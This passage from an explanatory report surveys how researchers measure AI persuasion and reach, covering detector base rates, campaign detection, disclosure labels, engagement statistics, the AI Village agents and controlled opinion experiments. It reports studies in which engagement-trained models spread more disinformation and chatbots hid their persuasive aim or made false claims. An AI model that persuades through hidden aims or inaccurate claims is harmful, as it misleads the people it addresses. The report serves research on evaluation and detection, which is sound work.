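If only 50 of the 10,000 posts were AI-written, the same detector would catch 40 and wrongly flag about 100 human posts. Only 29% of its flags would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are AI-written, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, then:

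share of flags that are correct = *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR]

Accuracy figures from tests with equal numbers of human and AI texts can mislead when most texts are human-written. Among 10,000 posts of which 500 are AI-written, a detector that is right 75% of the time on both kinds of text would correctly flag 375 posts and wrongly flag 2,375, so only 14% of its flags would be correct.

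False flags matter less to a researcher estimating the total amount of AI text than to a moderator, provided that missed AI posts offset them. In the first example, the detector raises 495 flags and there are 500 AI posts, so the researcher would get the total nearly right. A moderator who deleted every flagged post would wrongly delete the posts of 95 people. The errors nearly cancel only by luck, though, and with only 50 AI posts the researcher's estimate would be almost three times the true number.

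AI posts that go undetected can also distort comparisons between human and AI writing. *Machines in the Crowd?* used detection software to compare engagement with human and AI posts on Reddit, so any AI posts the software missed would have counted as human. If those posts were also the most lifelike, the AI group lacked the posts most likely to do well.

Even when a detector correctly flags text as machine-written, the person who used the model may not have meant to deceive anyone. Dawkins and colleagues point out that language models help people write in a language they do not know well. They also warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others.

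### Accounts and campaigns

Keeping up a convincing account is harder than writing one convincing post, because every post adds evidence. Suppose a weak detector is right about 70% of posts, whether a person or an AI wrote them. It wrongly flags three in ten human posts. But an investigator who checks 20 posts from each account, and treats the account as AI-run when the detector flags more than half of them, catches 95% of AI accounts and wrongly accuses fewer than 2% of human ones.

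The calculation assumes that each account is entirely human or entirely AI, and that the detector's mistakes are independent. But a person whose style resembles AI writing will trigger the detector repeatedly. In many campaigns, AI also writes drafts that people then select and edit, according to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026).

An account with a history must also stay in character. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3 8B, three of a user's past exchanges on X and asked it to write the user's next reply. They did this for 1,000 cases in English and 1,000 in German, then compared the model's replies as a group with the real ones. The model's replies covered more topics and were noticeably more positive, which can't be seen from a single reply. Further training on real exchanges brought the model's replies closer to the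 human ones. The model wrote only one reply per user, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could stay in character for months.

Investigators were already looking beyond single accounts before language models became common. GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* describes Russian trolls who posed as very different people but copied and pasted similar messages during the #OscarsSoWhite debate. Each account revealed little on its own. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists the traces investigators look for across accounts: identical text, matching posting times, and joint promotion of the same hashtags, links or users.

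Language models weaken the first of these clues because they can give every account its own wording. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues report in *Lost in Transformation* that simple measures of similarity between messages no longer detect such campaigns. The other clues remain, and not every campaign has changed its methods. The accounts studied in *Israel-Hamas War on X* still relied on copied text and concentrated reposting.

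Text detection can be combined with patterns across many messages. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS ONE, 2026) describes a method that runs a detector on each message, groups the results by user, period and topic, and looks for concentrations of AI text. A few doubtful flags scattered across a platform mean little, but many flags on one topic within a few hours may point to a campaign.

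Grimme tested the method by planting AI-written messages in streams of real posts, and the method detected the clear campaigns. It also found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. The planted campaigns are stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages were artificial, whereas nobody knows this for the election posts. A concentration of apparent AI text in those posts could come from a detector that misreads one popular style, or from many genuine supporters using AI to write about the same event, rather than from a coordinated campaign.

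Campaign-level methods can catch astroturfing, where a few people fake a popular movement, whether people or models wrote the posts. However, *On Capturing the Narrative* notes that these methods often work only in retrospect and may fail against new tactics. *TeleTwin* (2026) adds that text detectors, which a combined method depends on, are unreliable for short posts in several languages.

### Whether knowing the author changes the effect

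Passing as human would matter less if people responded to AI text the same way once they knew its source. Gallegos and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it.

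The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, averaged across the three groups, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label could therefore have reduced the effect by up to 30%, but not by much more. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

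Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found much the same in live conversation. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label added little information because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Opinions in that group moved by only 6.3 points.

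A general warning can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This cut the change in political attitudes by about 48% without significantly reducing general trust in AI. In both experiments, learning about a possible motive made people more resistant. But warnings do not always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), telling people that a model was prone to flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

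Some evidence also suggests that authorship can matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues used Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans. Telling people that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their own results do not extend to feeds.

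The kind of text may explain part of the difference. The evidence in an argument about paying student-athletes can be equally good whoever presents it, but an Airbnb profile is useful only if it describes a real host, and a product review only if the reviewer used the product. The story about the mother's ring is similar to the profile and the review, because readers side with the narrator believing that she exists. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI authorship if models write in a more personal, human-sounding way, but they tested only evidence-based arguments.

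An evaluator can therefore learn most of what matters about how persuasive a policy argument is without first testing whether it passes as human. Personal stories, reviews and apparent crowds may have no effect unless they pass. Passing can also determine whether anyone sees the text. Participants who saw an AI label were about as willing to share the argument as those who did not, but a moderator who removes AI posts stops them from spreading regardless of what readers think.

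## Winning an audience

Text that passes as human-written can still go unread. Outsiders rarely know how many people a post reached, so researchers rely on the numbers that platforms display, such as views, followers and likes. Each can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the writing.

### What the usual counts measure

A view count depends on the platform's ranking system as well as on the post. *#TulsaFlop* (2020), an analysis of 80,682 TikTok videos, concluded that videos gained visibility mainly through feedback loops, in which early responses lead the platform to show a video to more people, and that followers mattered less. Two equally good videos can therefore get very different view counts because the first few viewers of one happened to respond.

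How researchers collect posts also affects the numbers. In *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of tools for gathering TikTok data, Apify returned videos with more views than the two API-based tools did. If an evaluator used Apify to collect human posts for comparison, AI posts would need more views to match them.

Marketers often use follower counts to estimate reach, because only the platforms know how many people saw a post, as *Data Science for Influencer Marketing* (2019) explains. But people seldom unfollow an account. In *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks?*, Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2025) studied ten years of posts by 111 Facebook influencers and found that most kept nearly all their followers even after six months without posting.

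Follower counts are also a poor guide across platforms. In *Using ChatGPT in Content Marketing*, Aldous, Salminen and colleagues (2024) recorded the likes on 30 videos that the news outlet AJ+ had posted on several platforms. The videos averaged 7,007 likes on Instagram, where AJ+ had 947,000 followers, but only 117 on Twitter, where it had 1.2 million.

Likes and comments can come from software or from people returning a favour. *Measuring Influence on Instagram* (2018) found posts with more engagements than views, and linked them to bought engagement and to users who like each other's posts. Engagement can also be hostile. *When the Filter Bubble Bursts* (Abisheva, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2016) describes an amateur singer's music video that reached 13 million views in 2011, with 3.2 million dislikes and fewer than half a million likes.

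The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by views, shows how often people who saw a text acted on it. Like a persuasion effect, it doesn't measure the size of the audience. Advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, but purchases are rare, so Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) measured clicks in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

An account's history affects all of these counts. Galante and colleagues modelled popularity as a running total of past likes that fades over several months. In their best-fitting version, doubling an account's popularity raised the expected likes on its next post by about 62%. Popularity was not assigned at random, so some of that increase may reflect accounts that had learned to write better posts. Still, an evaluator who compares a model on a new account with a person on an old one is partly comparing the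 accounts. The Reddit story of August 2024 had no such advantage, because its author posted it from a new account.

### Why one viral post proves little

A small share of posts gets most of the attention on large platforms. Among the TikTok videos that *#TulsaFlop* examined, the top 1% received 76% of plays, while 86% of videos had 1,000 plays or fewer. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that the top 0.1% received 58.8% of views on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

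Statisticians often describe such counts with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. Abisheva and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this pattern in YouTube views and in votes on Reddit and Digg. Galante and colleagues adjusted the likes on each influencer's posts for popularity and found that, for over 98% of influencers, a lognormal distribution fit better than the alternatives they tried.

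If *σ* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of views, then:

mean views / median views = e^(*σ*²/2)

With *σ* = 2, the mean is about 7.4 times the median. A writer whose median post gets 1,000 views would average about 7,400 views per post, because occasional hits raise the mean.

Now suppose a model's posts have twice the median views of a person's, and the same spread. This is a large advantage, but if each writes one post, the model's post gets more views only about 60% of the time. To detect the difference reliably, an evaluator needs many posts from each:

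posts per group = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² / (ln 2)²

Here *z*₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With *σ* = 2, each group needs about 130 posts.

The formula assumes that views are lognormal, that both groups have the same spread and that each post's success is independent of the others'. Posting everything from one account would break the last assumption, because a hit brings in followers who then see the next post.

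The spread (*σ*) may also be greater than 2. *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) reports a mean of 65,125 views for YouTube videos and a median of 3,161, which implies a *σ* of about 2.5 if views are lognormal. An evaluator would then need about 200 videos per group. The concentration of plays on TikTok implies a *σ* of about 3, which would require roughly 300. Comparing posts on similar accounts in the same community would reduce the spread, and with a *σ* of 1 the evaluator would need only 33 videos per group.

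By the same arithmetic, a single hit is weak evidence that a writer is better than ordinary. Suppose posts in a community have a median of 1,000 views and a *σ* of 2. About one in 5,900 posts by an ordinary writer would reach the 1.3 million views of the Reddit story, compared with about one in 1,700 by a writer with twice the median. The better writer's posts are therefore about 3.5 times as likely to be hits of that size. But if such writers produce fewer than a fifth of all posts, most of these hits still come from ordinary writers.

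An evaluator also has to decide whether to compare writers by their median or mean views. A writer with a median of 500 views and a *σ* of 2.5 would average about 11,400 views per post, while one with a median of 1,000 and a *σ* of 2 would average about 7,400. Someone running a large campaign would prefer the first writer, despite the less consistent results, because the campaign's total reach depends on the mean.

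### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, is the closest thing to an open-ended test of reach. It gives a group of AI agents (models that can operate a computer on their own) a shared chat and a goal, and lets the public watch them work.

The project began in April 2025 with four agents, which were told to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. In *Season 1 Recap*, the organiser Shoshannah Tekofsky reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most effective. It set up the first donation page, tweeted actively, took questions from the public, sent a press release and posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people interested in effective charity. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit so that it could post there later, but Reddit suspended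 it for being a bot.

In November 2025 the organisers asked each agent to start a blog, join conversations with other bloggers and build an audience. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) recounts what happened in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain mistakes. Seven agents had published a post by the first evening. Some commented on data analysis blogs to find readers, telling a story about a dashboard that had shown one visitor to a site when there had been 121. Several people replied thoughtfully to the agents' posts, and one wrote a poem for two agents that were leaving the project.

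The agents also spent days fixing faulty automation that had nothing to do with finding readers. The summary gives no subscriber numbers and doesn't compare the agents with human bloggers. It shows that agents can publish readable posts and attract some readers, but not whether they did better than a new human blogger would have.

In 2026 the organisers repeated the charity drive with newer models, which chose to raise money for Doctors Without Borders. The agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* they raised only $510 from 17 donors. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to a loss of human interest. Donations in 2025 had come mainly from people watching the project. Fewer people followed it in 2026, partly because they could no longer join the agents' chat and partly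 because an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

The rules had also changed. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), written by one of the agents, quotes an organiser's instruction: "No unsolicited outreach to humans." The ban covered any website that had not shown interest in the agents' posts, including the EA Forum, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had posted the year before. The organisers later let agents request approval for outreach, but a technical fault lost the first day's requests. For weeks the agents also believed they had already beaten the 2025 total, which they thought was $232.

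Under these rules, the agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Measuring reach by the number of comments would have made the campaign look very busy, even though it had almost no human audience.

Tekofsky rejects the conclusion that the older models were better fundraisers, and describes the project as "not a lab experiment". The models, the rules, the charity, the agents' target and the public's interest all changed between the two drives, so the totals cannot show the effect of any one change. The organisers' own explanation, fading novelty, is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the ban on outreach. With only one drive a year, a single large gift could also have closed the gap. An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by running older and newer models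 at the same time, under the same rules and on separate new accounts, and by repeating the exercise many times.

The agents' other attempts to reach people had modest results. AI Digest reports that the agents emailed more than 50 charities and other non-governmental organisations about a poverty project and received no replies, and that about 25 people came to an event meant for 100. In May 2026 the organisers asked the agents to make YouTube videos for human viewers without promoting them. The one video that AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) singles out for its warm reception had 76 views.

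Openly artificial performers can still attract a very large audience. The AI streamer Neuro-sama had over 162,000 active subscribers in January 2026, the most of any channel on the streaming site Twitch, according to Influence Weekly's *Google Launches Creator Search Tool In Ads Platform For YouTube Partnership Discovery* (2026). That figure depends on the model's skill, but also on the channel's history, the work of the people behind it and the appeal of watching an AI, so it measures capability no better than the Village's 76 views do.

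### Comparing texts on real material

Researchers can remove much of this noise by varying only the text. Aldous and colleagues did so in an early comparison of AI and human marketing. In August 2023 they gave GPT-4 the transcripts of the 30 AJ+ videos and asked for a tweet, an Instagram caption and a Facebook post about each. They then showed 892 American social media users pairs of posts for the same video, one by AJ+ and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which.

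Facebook users preferred GPT-4's version in 541 of 903 comparisons, or 60%. Twitter users preferred it in 56%, and Instagram users showed no significant preference. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to read, like, comment on or share each post. On Facebook, GPT-4's posts scored higher on every measure, but only by 0.08 to 0.14 points. On Twitter and Instagram, nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

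These ratings record what people expected to do, and nobody had to stop scrolling to read the posts. Aldous and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read with care, whereas people usually glance at social media. GPT-4's posts were also longer, which may have helped them with attentive readers. The study therefore gives some evidence that a 2023 model could match a professional media team's captions, but it can't show whether GPT-4's captions would have reached more people.

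Meta, which owns Facebook, has tested AI-written text on people who were using the site normally. Jiang and colleagues at the company trained a small language model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements. They took past advertisements in which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture and target audience. They paired these texts and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the one with the higher click-through rate. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for excessive length and for straying too far from the original model.

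For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated well-written advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%, so even a trial this large could not determine the gain precisely.

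Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than a viral post or a charity drive. But the trial compared AdLlama only with another AI model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from the system having more variations to choose from.

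The number of times Facebook showed the advertisements did not change significantly. AdLlama got more clicks from an audience of about the same size rather than winning a larger one. On platforms that promote whatever people respond to, a higher response rate could also increase reach, but this trial does not show that it did.

The result matters for safety testing because Meta achieved it by training a small model on click data. AdLlama had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was few even for its time. Platforms and large advertisers can use click data to elicit this ability, but outside evaluators usually can't. An evaluator who tests a model as released may therefore underestimate how well it could attract clicks after such training.

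### Training for a simulated audience

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not whether more clickable text was less accurate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined that trade-off with simulated audiences. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media.

In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different biographies, each of whom commented on the posts and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the posts that most readers chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They then had the original and trained models write posts for 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation.

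The paper's summary reports a 7.5% increase in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen with text feedback, and both are easy to misread. The engagement figure doesn't count likes or shares. It means that simulated readers choosing between two posts picked the trained model's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The share of posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In one example, the news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model put the number at 80.

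With Llama, by contrast, text feedback made posts on this task slightly more popular but reduced the share flagged as disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%. For each type of simulated audience, El and Zou made 20 comparisons of harmful behaviour before and after training, across the three tasks, two models and two training methods. Harmful behaviour increased in 18 of them when the simulated people had biographies, but in only 13 when they had just demographic details such as age and income. Populist language in election messages and false claims about products increased in every comparison, although some increases were small.

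The disinformation counts are uncertain too. People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 of the social media posts and disagreed with two of them, one on a post it had flagged and one on a post it hadn't. When fewer than 5% of posts are flagged, an evaluator needs a much larger check to know how much of a change in the count is real.

A simulated audience is useful for studying how a training method changes a model. El and Zou could run thousands of comparisons cheaply and without misleading anyone, and could change the audience while keeping everything else fixed. Their results show that rewarding popularity can make a model less truthful even when it is instructed to stick to the facts. An evaluator would miss this by measuring only reach, or by checking the model's outputs only before such training. OpenAI's training service blocked El and Zou from training a model on election content, but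 they found no similar restriction on training for sales or engagement.

Simulated readers are much weaker evidence of how many real people a model would reach. El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people in the sales task. Participants preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. They did not run a similar test for social media posts, and they suggest that real users might use outside knowledge to penalise invented facts. On a real platform, someone might correct the false death toll in the comments, or thousands of people might share it before anyone noticed. The simulated readers could only compare two posts side by side and pick one.

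## Changing beliefs and actions in controlled experiments

El and Zou's simulated readers only had to pick the post they preferred. Measuring whether a text changes a real person's beliefs is harder, because nobody can observe what that person would have believed without reading it. Researchers therefore compare large groups of people.

### The standard experiment

A participant first rates how far they agree with a statement, such as that the voting age should fall to 16, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigns them at random to one of two groups. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks to a persuasive model. The control group does neither, or talks to a model about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate:

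persuasion effect = mean final rating in the treatment group − mean final rating in the control group

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. Anything else that changes the ratings, such as the day's news or a tendency to answer less strongly the second time, should affect both groups equally and cancel out when they are compared.

An effect of 10 points is an average. Every participant may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. Researchers often report these effects in "percentage points", so readers can easily mistake a 10-point effect for one person in ten changing sides.

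Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise, even though that rating does not appear in the formula. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two kinds of message. Without the adjustment, the researcher needs about 1,090 participants for each kind. If people's first ratings correlate with their final ones at 0.8, adjusting for them reduces that number to about 390. Differences of around 3 points are common in this field, so small experiments often miss real differences.

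### Ranking arguments instead of measuring change

Until early 2025 OpenAI used a quicker test that measured how persuasive people found a model's arguments, not whether their attitudes changed. The *o3-mini system card* describes the test, named ChangeMyView after a Reddit community of 4 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A model replied to the stated opinion, and human evaluators compared its reply with those of Reddit users. The score was the probability that a random reply from the model would be rated more persuasive than a random human one.

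OpenAI reported scores of about 80–90% for GPT-4o and its o1 models. It interpreted these as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, and set the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion at the 95th. The models were compared with Reddit commenters, so a high percentile did not mean that a model could beat a skilled writer. The ranking also doesn't measure whether a reply changed readers' beliefs, because one reply can be rated above another even if neither had any effect.

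OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, no longer lists ChangeMyView among its persuasion tests. The two remaining tests are games between models, including MakeMePay. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and repeat it over time.

*This House Debates AI* tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, each judged by five people. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score, so by the standards of competitive debating it was about as good as an experienced human. But these results don't show whether the model changed anyone's beliefs, because judges can award a debate to a side they disagree with and keep their own opinion.

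### Conversation against a written message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured attitude change on a much larger scale, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for a set position in a conversation of two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The average persuasion effect across all conditions was 9.4 points.

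Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead. Conversation had a larger effect than the message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The paper reports these as relative advantages of 41% and 52%. The 52% is consistent with the 6.9-point effect of GPT-4.5's message. The 41% looks slightly wrong, because Hackenburg and colleagues report a 6.1-point effect for GPT-4o's message, which would make the advantage 48%.

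A nine-minute conversation also contains more text than a 200-word message and takes longer, so the back-and-forth may not be why it works better. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A 3-point gap is easy to miss, so the two findings may not conflict.

The *Science* study also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

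| What changed | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in conversation instead of a written message | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

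The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

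Computing power is therefore not much of a barrier to building a persuasive model, although it would still take tens of thousands of conversations in which real people reported their opinions. As with Meta's AdLlama, testing only the released model would miss the gains in persuasiveness from further training.

Routine updates can also change how persuasive a model is, so a persuasion score can go out of date even when the model is sold under the same product name. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size.

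Personalisation had less effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded 1 point with any method. The experiments measured only the effect of giving models more information in advance. Participants also reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, and even a model without a profile can tailor its replies to what they say.

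### Facts, true and false

In the *Science* study, each model followed one of eight instructions. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or use deep canvassing, a technique for drawing out people's own experiences. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction.

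To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasion effect. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

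This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions and models but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or organise its argument better.

The extra claims were often wrong. Over the whole study, 81% of claims passed an automated fact-check, whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers'. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

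The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. If so, a filter that removed every false claim would make these conversations more accurate but leave much of their persuasive effect.

Factual arguments were also effective with voters. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises a study in *Nature*, in which David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became slightly more supportive,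 while opponents shifted towards that candidate by a larger amount. Evidence about policy was more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's personality.

In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right, even though the models had instructions to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out this imbalance in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its aim. The effects might still be smaller during a real campaign, when voters also hear from the other side.

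### Models against expert persuaders

A 10-point effect is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

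The first experiment compared the models with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half with real participants, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The models still moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters.

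In the second experiment, debaters first used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The researchers also added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed. Over the first two experiments, the unrestricted models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, and no individual human did better.

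| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters performed about equally. Since the restriction removed the AI's lead, most of that lead must have come from how much and how fast it could write. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they could not determine which mattered more.

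The researchers again attribute the result to information density. The restriction cut the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense that the AI understood them fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

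Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The humans' style of argument does not seem to explain why they were less persuasive than the AI. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than their fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was the same 6.0 points.

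The chat software is a more serious concern. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to stop people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would face neither limit, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the rules may have slowed their experts down. The experiments therefore compare AI with highly skilled people who had limited tools and had to compose every message on the spot. An uplift study would instead give the human persuaders an AI model and measure how much it helped them.

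For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than they did. Their experience probably came largely from speaking rather than typing, so the result may understate what they can do in their usual work.

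### Why an earlier review found no difference

A year before, the best summary of the evidence suggested that models and people were equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' *g*, which is approximately:

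*g* = (mean for AI − mean for humans) / standard deviation of individual scores

The average *g* was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the top of that interval is an AI advantage of about 2 points, while the 6-point lead over the debaters would be a *g* of 0.24. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

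One difference is the models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instructions had also improved, since every model in the 2026 opinion experiments was told to use the fact-based strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study.

The format probably matters at least as much. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message, and in five of those the messages had fewer than 200 words. A model cannot fit many extra claims into so little space, and its speed gives it no advantage when the reader sees only the finished text. Under similar conditions, the restricted AI only matched coached debaters. On this reading, both results are right, and models match people when length and pace are equal but outperform them in live conversation.

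The review gives this explanation only weak support. Its other five comparisons already involved conversations, and format made no significant difference when considered on its own. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and subject together, conversation did much better. But in the same calculation GPT-3 was also more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the calculation may be fitting noise, because it estimates five differences from only 12 results. A direct test would run an old and a new model in both formats, against the same people.

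The 12 results behind the average also differed a lot, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An evaluator would therefore learn little from an average of 0.02 about how a particular model will do in a particular setting.

### Signing and giving

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a model lead people to act on a cause as well as agree with it. In two experiments at the AI Security Institute, 14,779 British adults talked to a model about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. Participants could then go to a separate page and sign with their name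 and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

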